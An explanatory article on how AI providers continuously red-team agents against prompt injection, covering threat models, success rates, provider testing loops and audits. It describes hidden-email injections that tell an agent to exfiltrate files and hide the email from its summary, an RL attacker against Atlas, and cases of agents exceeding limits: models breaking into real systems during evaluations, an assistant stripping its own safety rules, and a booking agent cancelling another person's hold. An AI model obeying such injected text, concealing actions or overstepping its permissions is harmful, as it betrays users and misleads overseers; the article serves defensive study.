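# Continuous red-teaming of AI agents by service providers: how it works and how far its results can be trusted

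## AI agents, prompt injection and the companies that test for it

Continuous red-teaming of AI agents is security testing in which a company attacks its own AI systems on a schedule and after every relevant change, then uses the findings to make repairs and inform later tests. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser, email, files or a command line. The companies that do this testing are service providers ("providers"), which supply the model, the agent platform or the cloud infrastructure on which agents run. Much of their testing concerns prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

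### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an AI agent takes actions itself, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government security agencies from five countries describe an agent system as made up of a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

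The harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model can only output text. When that text is a request to use a tool, for example to open a file, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer.

The harness needs somebody's credentials to do this, often the user's own. Much of what it adds to the model's input comes from incoming mail, web pages and shared documents written by people the user has never met. An agent that goes wrong can send the payroll to a stranger, while a chatbot can only display bad text. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), rate a browser assistant that can only summarise pages as low-risk, and one that can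 send email, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target. According to a 2026 report by the firm Menlo, cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers have let an agent into their email and 20% into their financial accounts.

### The office agent and the supplier's email

Suppose a small firm runs an office agent that can read the mailbox, open files on the shared drive and send messages. Every morning the office manager asks it to summarise the new mail. One day an email arrives, apparently from a supplier, with a query about a late invoice. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the sender has instructed the agent to open the file of customers' bank details, send it to an outside address and leave this email out of the summary.

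The harness first gives the model the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and a description of the tools. The model outputs a request to read the inbox. The harness fetches the messages and adds their text to the input, including the white sentences, because the software reads characters regardless of their colour. The attacker's sentences and the manager's request are now parts of one text. If the model treats both as instructions, it outputs requests to open the file and then to send it. The harness does both under the manager's login, and the manager gets a summary with one email missing.

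In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the agent plants instructions in content that the agent will read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an employee outside the IT group who asks a software-patching agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, regardless of who is asking.

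Security engineers call a privileged program a "confused deputy" if someone with fewer rights can trick it into misusing its privileges. They can usually fix such a flaw, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that anyone can fully fix prompt injection. He compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never executes the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritise real instructions, label outside content as data, or screen incoming text for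 attacks. These measures make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out.

David C therefore puts more weight on fixed limits outside the model. He likes the rule that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Under that rule, the office agent would lose access to the shared drive as soon as it opened outside mail. This would prevent the theft, but also a good part of the work the firm wanted the agent for. Most firms will probably settle for looser limits, and then somebody has to find out how often attacks on the agent succeed.

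Attackers already try prompt injection outside the laboratory, though the scale is hard to judge. Google searched a public archive that gathers two to three billion web pages a month and found injections ranging from pranks ("Tweet like a bird") to attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found a page with instructions for a complete PayPal transaction, aimed at agents with payment tools. Help Net Security reports that neither company saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

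In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda described phishing emails that contained hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant, the same problem the office agent faces. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, one invoice email told the assistant to add a fake priority item changing a vendor's payment details to its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

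### Threat models and attack success

Before testing the office agent, a red team needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker can see and change and what counts as a successful attack. For the supplier's email, the team might assume that the attacker can send mail to the firm but cannot see the inbox, the manager's request or the standing instructions. The attack might count as successful if a file from the shared drive reaches an outside address. Changing any of these conditions changes the test. For example, an attacker who knows the exact file name has an easier job than one who must guess it.

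Gray Swan AI ran a public competition with AI developers and government institutes, using a threat model that was generous to attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios. In one, which is very close to the office agent's, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message tells the assistant to mark a critical deadline notice as read and omit it from the summary. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would be inserted, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know so much. However, participants had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's reply within the same conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore interpret their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and make no claim about how often attacks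 happen in the world.

A test also needs an equally exact definition of a successful attack. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), separates the user task (summarise the mail) from the injection task (send the file). The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. In most of the competition's scenarios, the agent also had to conceal what it had done. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored whether the final answer concealed it. If the office agent sent the file but told the manager about it, the attack would succeed by CAISI's definition but fail in most of the competition's scenarios.

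The attack success rate is the share of attacks that meet the definition. In the competition, each attempt counted as one attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. Some attacks succeeded against every one of the 13 models. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded.

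### Where red-teaming comes from

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the Cold War exercises that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, with teams that attacked classified systems to test their defences. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" to test their systems in much the same way.

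AI companies took up red-teaming later. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 and that the team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Few AI researchers outside such teams knew the term before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

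Majumdar and colleagues think AI red-teaming has lost part of the original military practice, which was to question a plan before anyone carried it out. AI companies mostly attack a model they have already built. A military-style red team would ask whether an agent that summarises mail needs access to the shared drive. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) describe a related gap, citing a review of 168 papers in which no computer-security red team had attacked an AI component and AI red teams had skipped standard stages such as scanning the surrounding software. They treat imitating the attacker as the defining feature of red-teaming, and an attacker takes whichever route is weakest.

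The term is distinct from two related ones, *penetration testing* and *red team exercise*. In penetration testing, as defined by NIST, the US standards agency, assessors start from a system and try to get past its security features, typically under specific constraints. A red team exercise, in NIST's glossary, starts from an adversary who wants to damage an organisation's mission, and takes place under conditions that reflect the real world. In practice the two overlap, and many people use the terms loosely.

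A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that anyone can run on any model, which makes it useful for comparing models. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that it can measure only harms that somebody has already thought of. Red-teaming takes more human work but can find new harms, which may then be added to the next benchmark. For example, the organisers of Gray Swan's competition made a benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks.

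### Who tests whom

Four parties are involved with the office agent. The model developer trains the language model and can retrain it to resist injected instructions. The agent platform or cloud host runs the harness and could make the agent ask for confirmation before sending any file outside the firm. The business that deploys the agent, here the small firm, decides which mailboxes and folders it may access. A security vendor sells testing or protection for other companies' agents. One company can fill several of these roles. Microsoft, for example, trains models, hosts other companies' agents and sells security products.

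In the simplest arrangement, a provider tests its own agent, as OpenAI does with its browser agent Atlas. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. Providers also use outside testers. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, argue that independent experts reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". OpenAI still decides which model version and instructions those experts get.

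A provider can also give its customers tools to run the tests themselves. Microsoft offers an "AI Red Teaming Agent" on Foundry, its platform for building and hosting agents. Customers can schedule continuous runs against an agent after they deploy it. For indirect injection, the tool plants attacks in made-up emails and documents, passes them to the agent through mock tools, and reports how often the agent took an unsafe action or leaked data. The small firm could use it if its office agent ran on Foundry, but Microsoft's documentation lists agents hosted elsewhere as unsupported, along with browser automation and non-Azure tools. The tests for leaked data are single-turn and in English only. A language model scores the results, so Microsoft advises customers to review them before acting on them.

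Developers and businesses that deploy agents also pay vendors to attack a system. These vendors are not always clearly separate from developers and governments. Gray Swan, for example, ran its competition with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and each participating developer received the attack data on its own models. Only the British and American government institutes received the full data.

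Finally, outsiders may test an agent without an invitation. In 2026, researchers at Salt Labs got past the safeguards of the agent Manus with a single email. They reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. TechRadar reports that the attack no longer works.

The small firm will rarely see any of this testing. It gets a product, and perhaps a published success rate or a line in an announcement. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that new AI products often come with the assurance that red-teamers have tested them. Whether that should reassure the firm depends partly on whether the provider's own testing finds and fixes the flaws that matter before somebody sends the supplier's email. It also depends on whether anyone outside the provider can rely on the reported results, given that the same company chose the attacks,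 scored them and sells the agent.

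## The testing loop at a provider, step by step

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have each described how they test agents repeatedly, or how their customers should. None of these descriptions covers the whole process, but together they make up a loop of nine steps:

1. List the agents, with their tools, permissions and data sources.
2. Write a threat model for each.
3. Build a copy of the live system with made-up data.
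4. Decide what triggers a test.
5. Search for attacks.
6. Judge and reproduce the ones that seem to work.
7. Fix the model, the harness or the permissions.
8. Keep each attack as a regression test, to run again after later changes.
9. Tell affected customers.

Suppose the small firm rents its office agent from a platform provider that supplies the same agent to thousands of other firms and runs the testing loop itself.

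### Preparing the test

The provider starts by combining scattered records, such as deployment logs and access settings, into one list. Foundry Control Plane, a console that Microsoft offers to companies with many agents, shows every agent, model and tool in a subscription in one searchable table. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, does something similar for agents built with Amazon's, Microsoft's, Salesforce's and Google's tools, according to Google Cloud. The list is incomplete when employees set up agents that nobody registers. Google Cloud cites this "shadow AI" as one reason for companies to red-team continually.

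Permissions are harder to list than agents because an agent can often do more than anyone uses it for. The office agent's entry records that it can open any file on the shared drive and send mail to any address, though the manager only asks it for summaries.

From each entry, the team works out which attacks to try and what would count as success. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, helps with this by dividing a browser agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat context, where the agent keeps its conversation history; the outside servers, mainly those running the model; the websites the user visits, each with its own private data; and the wider internet, including any page an attacker controls. The team looks for places where text or data can cross from one zone to another. For example, the supplier's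 email crosses from the internet into the chat context, and the bank details cross back out.

No team can test every crossing equally. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Google's browser team prioritizes routes that reach many people, such as advertisements and social media posts, and attacks that do lasting harm, such as those that make payments or steal credentials. A threat model fails when it leaves out a route. If the office agent's testers think only of email, they'll miss the same white text in a calendar invitation or a shared document.

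The third step needs a place where an attack can succeed without hurting anyone. Microsoft recommends a "purple environment", a copy that is separate from the live system but has similar resources. For the office agent, the provider invents a firm with a mailbox and a shared drive. It puts a unique code in the file of false bank details so the file is easy to recognise wherever it turns up. The copy's mail server accepts outgoing messages but does not deliver them.

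A test copy of an agent's environment can differ too much from the real one. Microsoft's testing tool can feed an agent made-up data through mock tools, but it can't yet imitate how the real tools behave, and Microsoft acknowledges that the data doesn't reflect what agents meet in practice. A real inbox, for example, can hold ten years of unfinished conversations. The copy may also be connected to real systems by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. They could reach those systems because the test environment had internet access, though Anthropic and its testing partner had believed it was sealed.

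### Triggers and the search for attacks

An agent that passed its tests may fail them later because somebody changed the model, the standing instructions, a tool or the documents it draws on. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests starting with quarterly tests for high-risk agents and two a year for the rest, with extra scans after a model upgrade or a new tool connection. The stricter *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells customers to scan automatically at every deployment and on a schedule, and to add regular exercises led by people.

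An agent tested only once a quarter could run for nearly three months on a model that nobody had attacked in that setting. Tests triggered by changes therefore matter more than scheduled ones. Developers can add them to the automated pipeline that builds and releases software, and Microsoft (2025) sells an interface for doing so. Parker describes how Google's Chrome team also reruns its attacks after engineering changes and uses the attack success rate to see immediately whether a change has made the agent more vulnerable.

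A change triggers a test only if the system detects it. If an employee moves the payroll onto the shared drive, the office agent can now leak it, but no pipeline will detect the change because the agent's software is the same. In the example, the change is easy to detect because the model developer releases a new version. The provider then queues a test before switching its customers over.

The search for attacks draws on several sources. The fullest account comes from Google's Workspace team, whose Gemini assistant reads mail and documents much as the office agent does. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources. Google's own specialists attack the product while posing as realistic users. Automated systems generate attacks and revise them. Outside researchers report flaws for a reward, and some get early access to unreleased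 features at live hacking events. Staff also follow social media, blogs and the press for attacks that others have made public, and try them on Google's products.

Automated searches usually start from known attacks. Chrome's starts with examples that security researchers wrote by hand, and language models then produce variations. Microsoft supplies a set of starting prompts and more than 20 ways of disguising them. Some encode the text or write it backwards, and one, Crescendo, builds up to the forbidden request over several turns. The weakness of such a search is that it tends to find attacks similar to those it started with.

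The supplier's original email fails against the new model. The automated attacker rewrites it as a polite note from the firm's accountant, saying that the auditors need the customer file before noon. This time, a message with an attachment arrives at the test mail server.

### From a suspected attack to a repair

The next step is to check whether the attack worked. For the office agent, a simple program can do this by searching the outgoing messages for the unique code. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the team sends the accountant's note 20 more times. Suppose the file gets out in six of those runs, and about as often with the older model that customers still use. Gavish explains that staff at Google reproduce each new vulnerability, check it against those already known, sort it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

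A language model acting as a judge can raise false alarms. A judge that matches patterns, as in Microsoft's test for leaked data, should catch an account number in the usual format but could miss one spelled out in words. Microsoft also removes the hostile inputs from the results of its cloud runs to spare developers from reading harmful text. A developer can then learn that an attack succeeded without seeing its text, which makes the weakness harder to fix.

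The fastest repairs Gavish describes are configuration changes, such as making the assistant ask the user first or limiting which tool it may use after another. Engineers can also block the exact wording of a known attack. Retraining takes longer. Google's team first uses a program called Simula to generate many artificial variants of each attack. It retrains the filters that detect injections on some of these variants and keeps others back to test the result. Engineers also rewrite the instructions of defences that are themselves language models, and Google trains Gemini on the new attack patterns. To measure a repair, the team runs the same simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence. Gavish reports that hardening Gemini has lowered the success rate of attacks, but gives no figures.

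Providers can intervene at a third point, the agent's permissions. AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, already let customers set which actions an agent may take. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced an added control that can check the input to each tool call and the output of each permitted action, and block suspected injections.

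The office agent's provider starts with the quickest fix, changing the harness that afternoon to ask for confirmation before any attachment goes to an outside address. It also passes the accountant's note to the model developer, which will train on variants of it for a later release. The provider leaves the permissions alone because many of its customers want an agent that can send files. The fix therefore depends on a busy manager reading the confirmation box before clicking "yes".

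The provider then adds the note to its regression tests. Microsoft advises teams to repeat the original attacks in each later scan, along with any invented since, and to compare the results with earlier ones. AWS also advises customers to keep scenarios, results and fixes in versioned storage.

An old attack can fail even though the agent is still vulnerable. A model trained on the accountant's note may have learnt to recognise that note and little else, which is why Google makes variants. Or somebody may have renamed a tool that the attack mentions. The attack can also fail by chance. If it still works on the repaired agent once in 20 attempts on average, a regression test of 20 runs will miss the weakness about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). A provider that wants to be sure has to run each old attack many times, and the collection of attacks grows with every cycle.

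### Telling customers

These companies write least about the last step when they describe their testing, though providers have long practice with it for ordinary software flaws. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for its agent platform include a February 2026 entry on a flaw in a component called Vertex AI Experiments. In it, Google identifies the affected versions and tells customers that they don't need to do anything.

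A prompt injection weakness doesn't fit this format well. Retraining the model only makes the accountant's note less likely to work, so there is no particular version that ends the problem, as there was for the Vertex flaw. To find out whether anyone had used the same trick on a customer before the repair, the provider would have to search customers' mail for similar messages, and it may have neither the right nor the records to do that. So the small firm probably sees a new confirmation box and a line in the release notes about improved security. It doesn't learn that its agent might have handed over the file in nearly a third of attempts.

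### OpenAI's Atlas programme

OpenAI launched the web browser ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025. In its agent mode, a model viewed web pages and clicked and typed in the user's own browser. That December, the company announced a security update after finding a new class of prompt injections through internal testing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a provider finds such attacks and acts on them.

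The attacker was a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most earlier automated red-teaming had produced simple failures, such as getting an agent to output a particular phrase or make a single wrong tool call. OpenAI wanted attacks that could steer an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps until it had sent an email or moved money. In a task that long, the attacker may learn only at the end whether it has succeeded, and reinforcement learning can work with such rare and late signals. OpenAI also chose this method because the attacker would improve whenever the underlying models did, and because its trial and error resembled the way human attackers adapt.

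The attacker model could test an attack while still reasoning. It wrote a candidate injection and sent it to a simulator, which ran the browser agent as though the agent had come across that text, then returned all of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revised and retested the injection several times before committing to a final version. This record gave it much more information than a pass or fail result. For instance, if the agent had dismissed a message because it came from a stranger, the attacker could make the next version look like the user's own words.

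OpenAI does not show these reasoning records to outside users, so its attacker had information that a criminal would lack. The company considers this an advantage, and it does help find flaws early, but it also makes it hard to tell how many of the attacks an outsider would have found.

OpenAI published one example. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. Later, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. According to OpenAI, the attacker also came up with strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

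OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still worked, and released one of these versions to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to identify improvements to monitoring, the safety instructions that accompany each task, and other safeguards around the model. When OpenAI sees real attackers using a technique against its products, it can also feed that technique into the loop, imitate it and adjust the defences. The company gives no example of an attack that came in this way.

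OpenAI doesn't explain how it decided that an attack had succeeded, and it gives no success rate from before or after the retraining. Its account shows that the loop ran from discovery to a released repair, but not how much harder the agent became to attack. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved, and advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions.

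Outsiders kept finding successful attacks, and at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026, the vendor Zenity Labs demonstrated one that took over Atlas and four rival browser agents when they visited a compromised page. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that some of the companies declined to patch it. OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August and later moved its abilities into a ChatGPT extension for Chrome, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. By then OpenAI was using automated attackers well beyond the browser. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI had presented an attack model called GPT-Red, and that it had used the model's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3.

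### When the customer configures the agent

With Atlas, OpenAI controlled the model, the harness and the updates that reached each user. Cloud providers control much less, because they run many customers' agents on shared systems and each customer decides what its agents can read and do.

When customers share a system, a single flaw can put many of them at risk. The flaw described in Google Cloud's February bulletin let an attacker without a login run code across the boundary between customers. No customer could properly test for that without attacking someone else's account, so the provider has to do it, using its own accounts on both sides of the boundary. One repair by the provider can then protect every customer at once.

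An agent's security also depends on how the customer configures it. Researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, attacked agents they had built on Amazon's Bedrock platform and got them to disclose their instructions and use tools with inputs the researchers chose. They found no flaw in Bedrock itself, and its built-in guardrail against prompt attacks stopped these attacks when the researchers switched it on. Customers control that setting, so a clean test of Bedrock would not have shown which customers were using the guardrail.

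Cloud providers have responded mainly by giving or selling customers tools to test their own agents. Microsoft's tools automate the most. From Foundry Control Plane, an administrator can schedule red-team scans for a whole fleet of agents. Previously, each team had to remember to run its own. The console collects results across projects so customers can see whether their agents are becoming more or less safe. It can also rerun old attacks, reproduce a reported problem and correct faulty settings in bulk.

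However, the console can list agents that the red-teaming tool can't test. Microsoft lets customers register agents that run on other companies' platforms, but the tool can attack only certain agents hosted on Foundry. Microsoft lists Foundry agents built as workflows as unsupported, along with calls to a customer's own functions and to other agents. An agent can therefore appear in the fleet's table even though the scheduled scans skip it, and an administrator who sees no failures beside its name might wrongly assume it passed.

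Amazon relies more on guidance to customers. Its testing product, AWS Security Agent, runs penetration tests on demand, with chains of attacks adapted to the customer's application. AWS tells customers to add human testers, who can explore problems specific to their own system, and to have attackers and defenders review the results together. It also warns against the common mistake of finding weaknesses without tracking whether anyone fixes them. Google Cloud sells both consulting and software. Its *Supercharge security with AI* describes threat modelling and red-teaming by Mandiant consultants, and Wiz has an automated "Red Agent". ITPro's *The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes* (2026) reports that this agent uses Wiz's inside view of the customer's cloud, whereas red teams typically work from the outside.

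Testing on a live platform is dangerous because a successful attack on an agent with real credentials is a real theft. Microsoft uses made-up data and keeps the test conversations out of its agent service's logs, so that harmful text doesn't end up in a customer's records. It also limits its attacks to avoid real-world effects, because it lacks a fully sealed environment. The tests may therefore understate what a determined attacker, who wouldn't hold back, could achieve.

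Responsibility for repairs is also divided. AWS's *Securing AI agents on Amazon Bedrock from shared responsibility to compliance evidence* makes the platform responsible for agents' identities, authorisation, credentials, monitoring and session separation, and customers responsible for what they build on top. The division is less clear when the provider supplies a risky default. Unit 42 found that AgentCore's default roles, the sets of permissions that come with its starter toolkit, were far too broad. An attacker who took over one agent could read other agents' memories and run every code interpreter. After Unit 42 reported this, AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are meant for development and testing and are not recommended for live use. Customers who had already deployed an agent with those roles would have to find the warning and narrow the permissions themselves.

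The small firm is in much the same position. If the office manager gets tired of the new confirmation box and turns it off, the provider's regression tests will still pass, because they run on the standard configuration with the box on. Only a test of the firm's own settings would catch the difference, and nobody at the firm has the job of running one.

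## How continuous testing differs from a one-off audit

The small firm could hire outsiders to test the office agent with the firm's own settings. That would be a one-off audit, an assessment of a system as it stood during one fixed period, ending in a report. A few specialists would work on the firm's agent for a week or two, write up what they found and leave. The provider's testing loop runs all year, but on a standard copy in which the confirmation box is always on. Audits and loops vary a good deal, but they typically compare as follows:

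| | One-off audit | Continuous red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | The agent and the organisation around it, including permissions, credentials and staff practice | How the agent behaves under attack, usually in a test copy |
| How often | Before a launch, or about once a year | On a schedule and after changes |
| Who does it | Usually outside specialists | Usually the provider's staff and automated attackers |
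| Access | Whatever the contract allows, for a limited time | Potentially everything the provider has, including unreleased versions |
| What readers receive | A report on findings, severity and repairs, often confidential | Internal results, and sometimes a published success rate |

Outsiders usually get less technical access than the provider's own team. OpenAI's automated attacker, for example, had access to the browser agent's reasoning records. But auditors can ask for material that would not help an attack program. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors of the leading AI companies should be able to interview staff and see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. At the office agent's provider, such notes might show that an engineer had proposed narrower file permissions and why the sales team objected.

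Audits and continuous testing also produce different evidence. In *Red teaming agentic AI*, a comparison from the security vendor Adversa AI, Sergey (2026) argues that an audit demonstrates outside expert review, while continuous testing demonstrates sustained discipline. Sergey recommends keeping human experts for the difficult scenarios, even though Adversa sells a platform for continuous testing.

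### How an audit goes out of date

Suppose the auditors finish on 1 March and report that none of their 300 attack emails got a file out of the firm. By April, the model developer may have released a new version that responds differently to the same emails. The provider may have edited the standing instructions because customers complained that the agent asked too many questions. The office manager may have connected the agent to the firm's calendar, so a stranger can now reach it by sending an invitation. Or someone may have published a new way of disguising instructions that the auditors could not have tried.

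A good change log would record the new model, the edited instructions and the calendar connection, but not the new attack method, because the agent hasn't changed. Somebody has to follow what attackers are doing and test again, as Google's Workspace team does.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A finding that the agent can open every file on the shared drive remains true until somebody narrows the permissions. The finding that no attack succeeded, which interests buyers most, goes out of date much more easily because it depends on the exact model, instructions, tools and attacks used in the test.

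### How much frequency helps

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the benefit of testing often. Suppose tests run every T days, and each one has a probability p of finding a given weakness, independently of the others. A weakness that appears at a random moment will exist for T/2 days on average before the next test. Finding it takes 1/p tests on average, and each test after the first adds another T days. The average time to discovery is therefore:

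T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an annual audit has an 80% chance of finding the weakness and an automated daily test has only a 5% chance each time it runs. The annual audit would take about 274 days on average to find it, and the daily test would take 19.5 days. Even a perfect annual audit would take half a year on average, because the weakness can appear at any time between audits. The daily test would be slower than the 80% audit only if it found the weakness less than about once in 274 runs.

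A weakness stays open until someone repairs it. If the repair takes another 90 days after discovery, the weakness stays open for about a year with the annual audit and about 110 days with the daily test. That is still a large improvement, but proportionally much smaller than the improvement in discovery time.

Assuming that daily tests are independent also makes them look more effective than they are. An automated attacker that sends much the same emails every day mostly repeats the previous day's test. Suppose it has a 10% daily chance of finding each weakness in the easier half and no chance of finding the rest. Its average daily chance per weakness is still 5%, but it will find each of the easier ones in 9.5 days on average and never find the others.

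For example, if the office agent's automated attacker only writes emails, it can't find a weakness in how the agent handles calendar invitations, even if it runs every hour instead of every day. An auditor who asks what else the agent reads may find the weakness, perhaps after many months, and the provider can then add invitations to its daily tests. Finding such gaps may be the most useful thing an audit can do for continuous testing.

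### What a deep audit can find

Some weaknesses are hard to find by attacking the agent. An automated test that checks whether a file reaches an outside address won't reveal that a former employee still has an administrator's login, that nobody reads security alerts at weekends, or that a product manager can overrule a failed test to meet a release date. Auditors can find these things by reading access lists and talking to staff.

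They can also follow a chain of small faults through several parts of a system. In July 2026, the law firm ZwillGen described an assessment of a consumer assistant that handles personal, business and household tasks. According to the article, republished on Mondaq, the testers used only the chat window available to any customer to gain full control of the agent's backend environment, remove the agent's safety instructions and turn it into a tool for attacking other users of the platform.

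The takeover depended on several faults. The agent could run commands in its own environment, including some that a general assistant rarely needs. Its safety rules were ordinary text in files that its account could edit. Its developers had also configured it to be resourceful and act without supervision, so it helped the testers work around obstacles. A product team reviewing any one of these choices might have accepted it as a convenience.

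A continuous testing loop that only checks whether an attacker can steal a file by sending the agent an email would probably miss most of this. Automated attackers can carry out long sequences of actions, as OpenAI's did against Atlas, but someone must first define taking over the backend as a success and give the attacker a safe place to try it.

ZwillGen sells such assessments, and outsiders can't check its account because it does not name the product. The testers also did not carry out the further attacks that the agent had planned. Since a revision on 28 August, the version of ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) on the firm's own site has omitted the story of the full takeover, without explaining the change. The case is a plausible example of what an open-ended assessment can uncover, but we can't infer much from it about how many agents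 have the same faults.

The revised article describes testers who give the agent a goal but not a route, put obstacles in its way, and watch whether it asks for help, stops, or tries to get past them. ZwillGen illustrates the danger with an Australian gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The agent cancelled another person's hold and moved its own user up the waiting list. There was no attacker, so a team testing only for prompt injection would have had no reason to look for this behavior.

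At the end of an audit, the firm gives the client a report on what a realistic attacker could achieve, which users could be affected and which controls failed, with the evidence needed to reproduce each finding. Unlike a typical testing loop, the firm also connects its findings to legal risks, for instance by checking them against the client's security promises to customers.

### Reviews at three speeds

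Brundage and colleagues propose combining these kinds of scrutiny and reviewing each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and incident response in depth once or twice a year, because these change slowly. A new release, training run or serious incident would trigger its own review of whether the company had put its controls in place and made sensible decisions. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, such as a model's behaviour and configuration, and alert people when the system departed from what the auditors had certified.

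The audit's conclusions would also expire. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the system, and define which changes require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would carry a warning or drop to a lower status until auditors completed the review. A simpler option is to give each certificate a fixed end date.

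For the office agent, a certificate might state that the attack emails failed against a particular model with the confirmation box on. It would lapse when the provider changed the model or the manager turned the box off. This would be far more useful to the firm than an undated assurance that red-teamers had tested the product. But somebody would have to monitor the firm's settings, and the manager might not want the provider or an auditor to do that.

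It is also hard to decide which changes should cancel a certificate. Financial auditors have thresholds for when an error is large enough to matter, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have not agreed on an equivalent. If every edit to the standing instructions cancelled the certificate, an agent that changes weekly would rarely have a valid one. If only a new model did, the certificate would stay valid after the agent was connected to a calendar. Companies would warn auditors of coming changes, but a small edit can have unexpected effects.

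The proposal is a long-term plan. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably benefit from more auditing. Their argument for expiry dates doesn't depend on that interest, though, and other industries already use versions of the idea. In aviation, for example, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if its activities change so that it no longer meets the requirements.

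### FedRAMP as a working precedent

FedRAMP, the US government programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, already combines reviews at different speeds. It issued new rules in June 2026, and AI companies are among the first to go through 20x, its faster certification process. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports that Perplexity was the first company to get a full 20x certification in Class C, the most common of the four classes. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government hold pilot certifications, and Anthropic has begun the process.

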